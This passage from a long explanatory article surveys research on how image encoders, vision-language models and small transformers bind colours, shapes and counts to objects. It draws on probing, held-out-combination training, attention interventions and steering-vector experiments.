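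If CLIP's vector for "blue cube" combines blue and cube by a simple rule, it should be predictable from the vectors for red cubes, red spheres and blue spheres. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from labels giving only the colour and shape of each object. The training scenes used between 10% and 90% of the possible colour-shape combinations, and the test scenes used only the rest. They then applied probes trained on real CLIP vectors to the predicted ones.

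| Vectors to predict | Concepts read correctly | Objects read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, pictures | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2, pictures | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, captions | 1.00 | 0.21 |

These are the best scores from networks of many sizes. The predicted vectors contained the right colours and shapes but rarely the right pairing. Two methods based on decision trees did no better. A formula that multiplies vectors for colours and shapes, similar to Smolensky's tensor product, gave an object score near zero.

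CLIP's lack of a simple rule for matching colours to shapes may explain why its image and text encoders disagree about binding. If each encoder had such a rule, training on common pairings would also align the encoders on rarer ones, such as purple cubes. Without one, training has to align each combination separately, and ordinary captions provide little pressure to do so. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far shows only that CLIP lacks a simple rule and that its encoders don't match, not that the first causes the second.

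Encoders that the same researchers trained from scratch learned rules that cover new objects while using one vector per input, so the single vector isn't itself the obstacle. This counts against the 2025 paper by Kang, Song and colleagues. *Is CLIP ideal?* claims to prove that no space like CLIP's can represent both the basic contents of a picture and which attributes belong to which object.

The failure to predict is also limited evidence, because it shows only that these methods couldn't find a rule from the few examples they had, with only CLEVR's 24 coloured solids to draw on. CLIP's code might still follow a rule that depends on details of a blue cube's appearance that the label "blue cube" leaves out.

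### What an object component represents

Each combination of colour and shape, such as "red cube" or "blue cube", has its own object component by definition. The component is therefore not an identity signal, since an identity signal for *cube* would stay the same when the cube changed colour. It doesn't pick out an individual either, because a second red cube in the picture would have the same component. The closest thing to a label for a kind is the concept component for *cube*, which averages over the colours. These experiments don't show whether the concept component is a true label or a sum of edges, corners and flat faces.

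The components are not memorised either. CLIP's training pictures presumably included few animals in the colours that the researchers gave them, yet the components for those animals are easy to read. Untrained encoders, which have memorised nothing, also have components. Much of each component is also predictable from its parts, since sums of concept vectors explain about 90% of the variation among CLIP's object components for captions and, if the vectors can differ by position, 83% for pictures. The information about the pairing is in the remainder. An object component is therefore best described as a code for one combination, made of a large shared part and a smaller part that nobody has yet been able to predict.

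There is some evidence that the smaller part isn't completely arbitrary, at least in DINOv2. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, made much more crowded pictures, each with 18 objects drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. They defined the *binding information* in a representation Z as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where O lists which of the 64 combinations are present. H(O) is the uncertainty about that list before anyone looks at the representation, 39.9 bits in their test, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimated the second term from the errors of a probe. Their best probe on the single summary vector of DINOv2-Large left 20.6 bits of uncertainty, so the vector held about 48.5% of the information. A probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, which means that the true share could be higher.

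Linear probes found just 14.3%, far less than their success on two-object scenes would suggest. A quadratic probe, which also multiplies pairs of numbers from the summary vector **x**, found 44.9%. The researchers then made the quadratic probes share weights. Each colour had one matrix U and each shape one matrix V, and the score for a red square was the dot product of U**x** for red and V**x** for square. Sharing weights left only 2.4 bits more uncertainty than using separate weights for every combination. It would probably add more uncertainty if the 64 codes had nothing in common. But the probe was trained on examples of every combination, so the result doesn't contradict the failure to predict new combinations.

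### Which patches belong to the same object

The same network has much more binding information before it reduces the picture to one vector. DINOv2 and the picture encoders in the CLIP models discussed here are *vision transformers*, which divide a picture into a grid of small patches and compute a vector for each. When Huang and colleagues gave their probe all of DINOv2's final patch vectors, it recovered 92.2% of the binding information.

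Dividing an image into patches makes part of the problem easy, because a patch on the edge of a red square contains both the colour and a piece of the outline. The network still has to record which patches belong to the same object.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with pairs of patches from ordinary photographs. The probe projects the two patch vectors into a small subspace and uses their dot product there to predict whether the patches belong to the same object. A probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

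| Model | Training task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give similar outputs for different views of one picture | 90.2% |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four are large vision transformers, so the design alone doesn't produce the signal. The training task probably matters a great deal, though the models' training images also differed.

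The probe seems to do more than recognise kinds of things, since probes that first assigned each patch to a class such as "car" and then compared the classes did worse. The researchers also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the probe could tell the identical cars apart. In later layers, it increasingly grouped the patches of all the red cars together, and information about each patch's position also declined. The signal for *this car* thus seems to weaken as the signal for *car* strengthens, which suggests that the network keeps the two at least partly separate.

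To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's activation that their probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of a picture. They then retrained a small network to outline each object from the altered activations. The score for overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 35.1 to 28.2. Replacing the same part with the average for the patch's true object raised the score to 37.0. Shuffling also made DINOv2 worse at its own training task. This is better evidence than decoding alone, but the shuffled part of the activations may contain more than binding, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that binding causes the better performance.

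Some of the grouping depends on outlines. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used pictures of two identical blobs, so that colour and texture couldn't show which patches went together. They trained the same kind of probe on intact blobs, then tested it on blobs whose patches they had rotated or rearranged to break the outline. Across a range of vision transformers, the probe generally did better on intact blobs. It still scored far above chance on the broken ones, so the models must also use other cues, such as how close the patches are.

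The researchers traced the use of outlines to particular attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, which attend more to a neighbouring patch when the outline continues smoothly into it. When they replaced the output of the five most sensitive heads with an average, the probe usually lost more accuracy on intact blobs than on broken ones. Removing random heads often made less of a difference between the two.

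### Models that answer questions about pictures

A *vision-language model* passes patch vectors to a language model, which can answer questions about the picture. The single-vector limit doesn't apply to these models, but they have made binding errors too. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all now several generations old. The models always detected a green circle among red ones, even with 50 objects in the picture. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

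The errors depended on which features the objects shared, not only on how many objects there were. If a picture contains a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model may report a yellow X that isn't there. Models made more errors when describing pictures that contained more sets of three like this. They counted objects most accurately when every object had its own colour and shape.

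Campbell and colleagues argue that these mistakes are evidence of separate codes for colour and shape. A model that reuses one signal for yellow and another for X can combine them wrongly, turning a green X and a yellow triangle into a yellow X. A model with an unrelated code for every combination would not be expected to make this mistake. On this view, separate codes help with new combinations but also make these errors possible.

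*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) supports the argument with measurements of a later model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It compared the patch vectors of single coloured letters. Letters that shared either colour or shape had vectors of intermediate similarity, as expected if the model encodes colour and shape separately. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from separate codes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination had its own unrelated code. The vectors could still contain a smaller part specific to each combination, as CLIP's do. When the model searched for a target among many objects, its attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target.

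### Places as tags

When an image model keeps objects apart, it seems to use their positions in the picture. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of six coloured shapes with a caption that described five of them, and let the model describe the sixth. At the end of the caption, the activation in layers 19 and 20 mainly encoded the sixth object's position. A few layers later, it encoded the object's colour and shape. In patching experiments on two-object pictures, they identified one set of attention heads that computes an object's position and a later set that uses the position to retrieve its features.

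They then swapped the places of two objects by editing the attention keys of the objects' patches, using the method Feng and Steinhardt used to swap tags in text. When the model had to name the first object's colour, it named the second's 93 to 99% of the time, as long as the edit covered the layers where the fetching happens.

These *position IDs* are like Treisman's object files in one respect, because a position can hold a record of an object whatever its features. Like the tags in text, they don't identify what kind of thing the object is or which known individual it is.

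The position signal was weaker in pictures whose objects shared colours and shapes. To test whether this caused errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the layer 18 activation at the end of the caption with an average from pictures that had more varied objects and the missing object in the same place. The accuracy below is for describing the missing object.

| Grid of objects | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, activation replaced |
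|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so blurred position information is one cause of the errors but probably not the only one. The experiments tested only one model.

Vision-language models also retrieve by content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that adding pictures to a small model's training shifted it from retrieving by position towards retrieving by content, which worked better on unfamiliar inputs. Large vision-language models relied more on content than comparable text-only models did.

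People avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time, and a model can learn to do something similar. Molmo-7B's developers trained it to write each object's coordinates before it answers, and it attends to the objects one by one as it writes. Haputhanthri and colleagues found attention heads in layer 19 that control this. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates.

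They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count shapes in pictures with up to ten objects. One gave the number immediately, and the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Both were accurate on pictures like those in training. With 11 to 15 objects, the version that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy, while the listing version still did well. In a search task, too, only the listing version handled more targets than it had seen in training. Part of the benefit may come from the list itself, because once the model has written "gray" next to "F", the pairing is in the text, and language models have other ways to keep track of pairings in text.

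## Networks trained with some combinations held out

Nobody has a full record of the coloured shapes in CLIP's training pictures. If CLIP recognises a purple cube, it may have combined purple with cube, or its training data may have included many purple cubes. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by training a network from scratch on data they made themselves and holding certain combinations out for the test.

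### Building a fair test

Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the training data contains six of the nine combinations.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | test | train | train |
| Blue | train | test | train |
| Green | train | train | test |

Every colour and every shape appears in training, so a failure on the held-out red square can't be due to an unfamiliar colour or shape. Each colour also needs to appear with more than one shape, and each shape with more than one colour. If every red thing in training were a circle and every circle were red, nothing in the data would show whether the label "red" meant the colour or the shape.

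*Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (2026) calculates the minimum number of training combinations by counting the effects a network must learn. If a picture's code is the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape, a 3-by-3 grid has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 effects, so training needs at least five combinations. The six in the table are enough. For example, the code for a red square equals the code for a red triangle, minus the code for a blue triangle, plus the code for a blue square.

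A picture of a red square alone can't test binding, so the picture needs a second object, such as a blue circle. A bag of concepts for this picture lists red, blue, square and circle. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the network has to choose between "red square" and a randomly picked combination that is absent from the picture. Five of the seven absent combinations contain green or triangle, so the list rules them out. The other two, blue square and red circle, fit the list as well as the right answer does, so a bag of concepts would have to guess. It would therefore score (5 + 2 × ½)/7, or 86%. With 20 colours and 20 shapes it would score 99.7%.

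So the wrong answers have to swap attributes between the objects present. A network that represents the scene as a bag of concepts then scores 50%. A network biased toward combinations it saw in training can score even lower, because in this grid both swapped objects appeared in training and neither correct object did.

### Separate codes for separate attributes

Work on held-out combinations began with the hope that a network could recombine attribute values it already knew if it had a *disentangled* representation, which keeps each attribute in a separate part of the code. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued for this idea, and *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) illustrated it with the example that people can imagine a pink elephant without having seen one. The 2018 paper also tested it by retraining a network without some kinds of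 handwritten digit, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, and the network could still reconstruct them.

Larger studies were discouraging. Montero and colleagues (2021, 2022) concluded that a model's ability to combine attributes had little to do with how well it separated them. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used 17 methods to train more than 2,000 models to predict attributes such as size and position, leaving a whole corner of the grid of combinations out of training. Accuracy on the new combinations fell most for photographs of real objects and only slightly for generated faces. Methods designed to separate attributes did no better than ordinary training with labels, although among those methods, cleaner separation correlated with better results (0.63).

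Schott and colleagues also trained a readout on a perfectly separated code that they supplied, and it handled new combinations almost without error. The learned codes probably failed because a network can separate size from shape on the combinations in its training data but still mix them on others.

Networks can fail on new combinations even when their inputs represent each attribute separately. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), Liang, Qian and colleagues gave networks the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a blurry spot as separate inputs and trained them to draw it. The training pictures covered every horizontal and every vertical position, but none had a spot in the central region. When asked for a spot there, the networks drew several, blending training pictures that had the right horizontal position with others that had the right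 vertical one. Measurements of each layer showed that the two coordinates became more mixed toward the output. The networks succeeded when the researchers changed either the networks' design or the choice of training pictures to keep the coordinates separate all the way into the output picture.

The two results are compatible because the readout in Schott only had to copy values out of a separated code, while Liang's networks had to compute a picture from one. Each layer of that computation could mix the coordinates again.

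### How many combinations a network needs

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to name two attributes of a single object. One of their set-ups matches the grid above, with three values per attribute and each value paired with two values of the other attribute in training. The classifiers were nearly perfect on combinations from training. On new ones, their accuracy at naming a coloured digit fell by about 78 percentage points, to below the 33% expected from guessing. This is probably because they had learned to use colour as evidence about the digit. Each colour appeared with only two of the three digits in training, and the test always paired it with the third.

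The classifiers improved as training covered more of the grid:

- With under 10% of the combinations, even probes trained on every combination had trouble reading the attributes.
- Between 25% and 75%, such probes could read the attributes perfectly, but the classifiers themselves scored only 60 to 80% on new combinations.
- Above 75%, the classifiers passed 90% on most datasets. Their embeddings were now close to sums of one vector per value, with nearly perpendicular directions for the two attributes, much as the theorem about new combinations requires.

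These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best version of each network by looking at its test results.

They also report that using four times as many pictures of the same combinations barely helped. But in that experiment each colour was paired with a single, different shape, so colour and shape always changed together, and no number of pictures could have taught the network to tell them apart.

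Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, to draw four shapes in eight colours. They kept the total number of training pictures fixed and spread them over more or fewer of the 32 shape-colour combinations. Models trained on more combinations drew new ones more accurately, even though they were given fewer pictures of each training combination. When trained on 75% of the combinations, the network drew all the held-out ones correctly. More pictures of the same combinations gave no consistent gain.

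Networks were more accurate on new combinations when each shape had appeared with more colours in training. Accuracy was near 40% with an average of two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

Colour and shape are an easy pair, though. The table shows accuracy on new combinations for the attribute in the second column. In these experiments, the total number of pictures grew with coverage.

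| Pair of attributes | Attribute scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and number of objects | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Part of the failure in the last row comes from the scoring. The models often drew objects that touched, and the scoring program treated those as one object.

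An earlier study of diffusion models, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), explains why the ability to combine attributes can seem to appear suddenly. A picture counted as right only if every attribute was right, so the success rates for the attributes multiply. If a network gets size, colour and shape right 30% of the time each, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 2.7% of the time. When each rate rises to 90%, it gets all three right 73% of the time.

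### When two objects are in view

None of these experiments required binding, because no picture contained two objects with different properties. Uselis and colleagues tested binding in the second half of *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the 2026 study that failed to find a simple rule in CLIP's vectors. They trained pairs of encoders to match scenes with queries, as CLIP matches pictures with captions, but both encoders read lists of symbols. One encoder turned a scene with one or two objects into a vector of 512 numbers. The other did the same for a query, which named either one attribute value or a whole object.

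The test scenes contained only held-out objects, and the wrong answers swapped attributes between them.

| Possible objects | Share of objects needed in training | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | about 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | about 750 |
| 125,000 | between 30% and 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

In the largest case, the encoders scored below chance with 30% of the objects and almost perfectly with 40%. That case has more than 15 billion possible two-object scenes, so memorising scenes can't explain the success. At every size, recognising which values were present took much less coverage than recognising which belonged together.

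The threshold percentage falls as the number of possible objects grows, but each value is paired with more values of the other attribute at the threshold. With 20 values for each of two attributes, training on half the objects pairs each value with about ten values of the other attribute. With 50 values for each, training on 30% pairs each value with about 15. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the same thresholds apply to another network or dataset.

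Besides better coverage than CLIP, these encoders had training that used swapped objects as wrong answers. An encoder that represented only a bag of concepts would have kept making errors on these, and training would have corrected them. CLIP's batches of ordinary captions rarely contain such pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that coverage alone is enough for binding new combinations.

### Adding and multiplying

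Uselis and colleagues then asked what rule the successful encoders had learned. They tried to predict each scene's vector from its attribute values with three formulas. For a red square followed by a blue circle, the additive formula is

**u**(red) + **u**(square) + **u**(blue) + **u**(circle).

The second formula adds a product for each object:

**v**₁(red) ⊙ **v**₁(square) + **v**₂(blue) ⊙ **v**₂(circle),

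where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and **v**₁ and **v**₂ are separate sets of vectors for the first and second objects. The *global product* formula instead adds one product for the whole scene:

**v**₁(red) ⊙ **v**₁(square) ⊙ **v**₂(blue) ⊙ **v**₂(circle).

All the vectors in these formulas are learned. Multiplying them entry by entry, unlike adding them, distinguishes a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. For example, if one entry is 1 for red and square and −1 for blue and circle, whichever object they describe, the products for the first pair add up to 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. If the colours are swapped, the total is (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −2. Adding the four numbers would give 0 both times. The entry-by-entry product is the diagonal of the grid in Smolensky's tensor product, so it binds two vectors into one of the same length.

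The global product needs separate vectors for the first and second objects. Without them, it would equal 1 for both scenes with the numbers above, because the same four numbers multiply to the same result in any order.

On held-out objects, the additive formula predicted which values were present but not which belonged together. Both product formulas did much better, and the global product did best, especially when there were many possible objects. The additive formula has no separate vectors for the first and second objects, which puts it at a disadvantage here. Adding them would make the two scenes' vectors different, but a linear probe still couldn't read the pairing, for the same reason that it can't with vectors for "red on the left" and "cube on the left".

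The researchers also fitted the global product to about 500 encoders with different training settings, using half of the possible objects each time. The better an encoder handled new objects, the better the formula predicted its vectors. Some of this correlation may be built into the measurement, because no formula can score well by predicting an encoder's code for a new object if the encoder has no usable code for it. The correlation held when the number of possible objects was large, but was slightly weaker.

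The main results also held for images. The researchers trained encoders on pictures of squares with coloured borders, using 50 colours for the squares and 50 for the borders. In the hardest version, the squares overlapped under speckled noise. The global product again predicted the codes for new objects, although it had failed to do so for pretrained CLIP.

These product codes are consistent with the sums that the same group found in 2025 for single objects. A sum loses no information when only one object is in view. The formulas that work for two objects keep the sum and add a product, so one vector can encode both which values are present and how they pair up.

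Diffusion models also have trouble with new scenes that contain two objects. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained them to draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, and held out up to 80 of the 100 colour pairs. Accuracy on the held-out pairs fell as their number grew, and rose with larger training sets. The models did better on colours than on the number of objects, and worst on spatial relations. In a harder version with everyday objects, the models often drew only one of the two objects if the pair had never appeared together in training.

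This is a different kind of novelty, because red spheres and blue cubes both appeared in training, just never in the same picture. The network also received the sphere's colour and the cube's colour as separate inputs, so it didn't have to work out which colour belonged to which shape. When it drew the wrong colour, it typically drew a similar one, such as red or blue instead of purple.

### Data that forces a general rule

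Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, examined the internal workings of networks to see whether varied training data changes how they solve a task, not only how well. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models, on sequences of arbitrary words. A sequence might begin with "dog cat dog", which follows the pattern ABA, or "dog cat cat", which follows ABB. Two new words follow, such as "sun map", and the network has to complete the pattern with "sun" for ABA or "map" for ABB.

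A network could solve this by computing a signal for "the third word has role A", whatever the word is. To test for such a signal, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA sequences, and did the same for ABB sequences built from the same words. This was meant to isolate the role, much as Feng and Steinhardt isolated binding tags. They then took a new ABA sequence and, at every layer, subtracted the ABA average from the third word's activations and added the ABB average. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the network then gave the answer for the other pattern.

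They measured it when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

| Words in the vocabulary | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 or more | close to 100% |

The networks with 100 words could do the task but had almost no role signal that worked across words. Training a network of this kind on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%, though the ten patterns were also longer.

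The low flip rates reflect the method that a network learns first. When training continued well past high accuracy, the flip rate rose sharply in the small vocabularies too. With 50 words, the rise took about 6.5 times as long as learning the task. A network with half a million parameters instead of 86 million had a flip rate of 96% by the time it could do the task. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the larger network used first.

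### When each word has a fixed role

Li and Webb also varied how reliably a word's identity predicted its role, from training sets where any word could be A or B to ones where half the words appeared only as A and half only as B. With the words fully divided, a network could use the third word's group instead of the pattern. As identity became a better predictor of role, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, while accuracy on ordinary test sequences stayed near its maximum.

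They then reversed the two groups of words. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on fixed roles failed because the associations they had learned now led to the wrong answer. Networks with large vocabularies did well even when every word's role was fixed in training.

The failure with 100 words supports chanind's conjecture that a model may detect "elephant + grey" if its training data includes no pink elephants. But networks succeeded with large vocabularies, so a network doesn't always learn the shortcut, even when training never penalises it. Comparing the third word with the first two takes the same computation for any vocabulary, while memorising the role of every word gets harder as the vocabulary grows.

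The design of the network made little difference. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help with abstract rules and trained each version with 10,000 words. Two of the altered versions had a flip rate of 100%, and a third, which used a small network instead of a dot product to compare words, averaged about 90%. A plain *multilayer perceptron*, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

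Design may still matter. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and report that a design meant to keep attributes apart improved accuracy on new combinations by 23% over standard ones. Li and Webb compared designs using plentiful, varied data, but a good design may help most when many combinations are missing.

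### Fixed roles in a binding task

Li and Webb's last task is closer to the question of entities and attributes. The network read a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb replaced the average activation for "the first pair" with that for "the second pair" at the final word, or the reverse, and counted how often the network gave the other person's attribute. They computed the averages without using the test names.

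| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary of five words | 23% |
| Larger vocabularies | at or near 100% |
| Every word can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| Every word is always one or the other | 44% |

A multilayer perceptron also reached 100%.

The fall to 44% is harder to interpret than the similar fall in the pattern task. The fact that "Bob" is always a name doesn't determine whether Bob is friendly or tall, so the network still has to link the two words. It may have linked them in another way, such as finding the earlier "Bob" and reading the word after it, much like the lexical retrieval that large models use for long lists.

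Fixed roles are also normal in real language. "Alice" is nearly always a name and "tall" nearly always a description, yet large language models trained on such text have binding IDs. Other variety in the text, such as the huge number of names and the many ways of saying that someone is tall, may make up for the fixed roles.

### From artificial data to large models

Real training data covers only a small part of the possible combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and found that most pairs were missing. Plausible phrases such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never appeared. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives, there would be 10 million pairs, and a network that needed 30% of them would have to see 3 million. The share needed may be far lower with that many pairs,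 since it fell as the number of objects rose from 400 to 2,500, but nobody has measured it.

Large pretrained models seem to represent attributes in a way that only partly generalises to new combinations. Uselis and colleagues estimated vectors for attribute values in CLIP and DINOv2 from two combinations per value. Using these vectors, they could identify some attributes in new combinations more than 90% of the time and others much less often. The vectors worked best for colours in CLIP and for shapes in DINOv2. This fits the view that such models learn a general code for the attributes that vary most freely in their data, although the study didn't measure how freely each attribute varied.

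Small networks may also use different mechanisms from large ones. Li and Webb found that their transformers identified the pattern with attention heads like those in large language models, but used a different method to apply it to the new words.

Unlike elephants, the artificial objects also have no typical attributes. In the symbol experiments, an object is a list of values, and nothing marks the shape as the entity and the colour as its attribute. Any shape can have any colour, and the researchers choose the training combinations without regard to what is typical. A network that passes the test has a signal for "square" that works with new colours. But a real elephant's trunk, size and colour nearly always occur together, and these experiments don't test whether a network can represent a kind of object separately from its typical attributes.

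## Tests on familiar things with unusual attributes

A rabbit nearly always has two ears. If researchers show a model a rabbit with four ears and ask how many ears the rabbit has, and the model answers "two", the error could have at least three causes.

A model that fails on a rabbit with four ears may not have encoded the combination. Its activations would then be almost the same as for an ordinary rabbit, and no later step could recover the extra ears. Or the model may have encoded four ears, but its knowledge of rabbits overrode that information before it answered. It may also have understood the combination but been unable to produce it in the form the task required. This matters most for models that draw, which might correctly explain what "a rabbit with four ears" means and still draw only two ears.

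All three failures lead to the same wrong answer, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. A probe can test whether the extra ears are decodable. If rewording the question or hiding the rest of the rabbit corrects the answer, the model probably had the information and something overrode it. If the model describes the rabbit correctly in words but draws it wrong, the problem is probably in producing the picture.

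### Counting legs and ears

The best models available in May 2025 usually failed this kind of test. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. On ordinary pictures of animals, logos, flags and game boards, all five identified every subject and counted correctly every time. On altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered version.

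That average covers seven tasks, and some of them, such as optical illusions, have little to do with entities. The task closest to the rabbit used 91 animals, each with one extra leg, and the models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were right about 25% of the time across all seven tasks, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

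A linear probe on the models' vision encoders reached 95.26% accuracy at counting legs. This suggests that the encoders represented the extra leg and that the error came later. But the probe might have picked up traces of editing, since an image model had added all the extra legs.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set of 554 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Sixteen models chose among four possible counts.

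| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The figures for people are majority votes of 25 viewers per picture, so one person would probably do a little worse. The best models on altered pictures were Gemma-4-31B, at 64.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B, at 62.1%, both of which have open weights. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did worse. All the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

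The two studies used different pictures, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress. Vo and colleagues usually made the smallest possible change, such as one extra leg, while the newer set includes a giraffe with five heads.

Poor counting alone doesn't explain the errors. The models picked the usual count in 77% of their errors, but would have picked it in only about a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. They also gave the usual count far more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22–36%).

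### Was the right count available?

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models had the evidence they needed but underused it. To find the source of the usual answer, they replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question. This changed almost nothing, so the model must have recognised the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning that some pictures had unrealistic counts. Reasoning before answering added 3.8 points in the four models they tested.

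They then measured how much attention the models gave to the image patches showing the altered parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these patches received 35.2% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. To test whether this attention affected the answers, they increased it. Attention scores pass through an exponential function before the model turns them into shares, so adding log 3 to a patch's score triples its weight relative to the others. If the altered ears had 2% of a head's attention, this would raise their share to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.98), or about 5.8%.

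This raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points in the 14 open models, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. The change can't have added evidence of extra ears to the patch vectors, so where it corrected an answer, the model already had some of the evidence. But the researchers had marked where to look, which is a useful hint, and the gain is less than a tenth of the 42-point accuracy gap between ordinary and altered pictures. For most of the remaining errors, the experiment doesn't show whether the model had encoded the right count.

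*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) provides some further evidence of overriding by changing the words and keeping the picture fixed. In one example, the model sees a picture of a girl smelling a mushroom and supplies the missing word in a caption. With the original caption, "nose" had a probability of 0.998 from the text alone. A rewording with the same meaning lowered this to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". The paper presents ten such cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the effect is.

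### Steering between the picture and the usual answer

Models are much better at reporting unusual colours than unusual counts. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of familiar objects, turning a strawberry blue, for example. They asked three models either "What color is this strawberry?" (correct answer "blue") or "What color are most strawberries?" (correct answer "red").

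| Model | "This", altered picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro | 83% | 85% | 43% |

Here the models often gave the colour in the picture even when the question asked about strawberries in general. This was their main error, and it was the opposite of the one in counting.

Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the model's final readout to the activations at earlier layers to see how the answer developed. With a blue strawberry and the "most" question, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and later layers, and "blue" often overtook it near the end. With the "this" question, "blue" was usually ahead by the middle layers.

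They then built a *steering vector*, a vector that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations. They showed the model each altered picture twice, once with each question, and recorded the activation **h** at the last word of the prompt. The steering vector is the average difference:

**s** = mean(**h**("this") − **h**("most")).

Adding **s** over several layers makes the model more likely to answer from the picture, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to give the usual fact. The researchers tested this on questions the model had got wrong and counted how often its answer switched.

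| Attribute | Switched to the picture | Switched to the usual fact |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90–94% | 46–57% |
| Size | 67–86% | 28–52% |

On average, answers switched to match the picture 92.5% of the time for colour and 74.6% for size. The size questions were harder because the model had to compare two objects, such as a strawberry and a fly drawn larger than the strawberry.

The vector is an average over many objects and colours, so it can hardly contain the answer "blue" for a particular strawberry. It seems to change which information the model uses, and adding it increased attention to the picture. This is good evidence that the models had encoded the unusual colour even when they answered "red".

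If a model answers "red" when asked the colour of a strawberry in a picture, the answer is limited evidence about how the model represents the strawberry. The question contains the word "strawberry", so the model can retrieve "red" from the word without recognising the fruit in the picture.

### What the count implies about the rabbit

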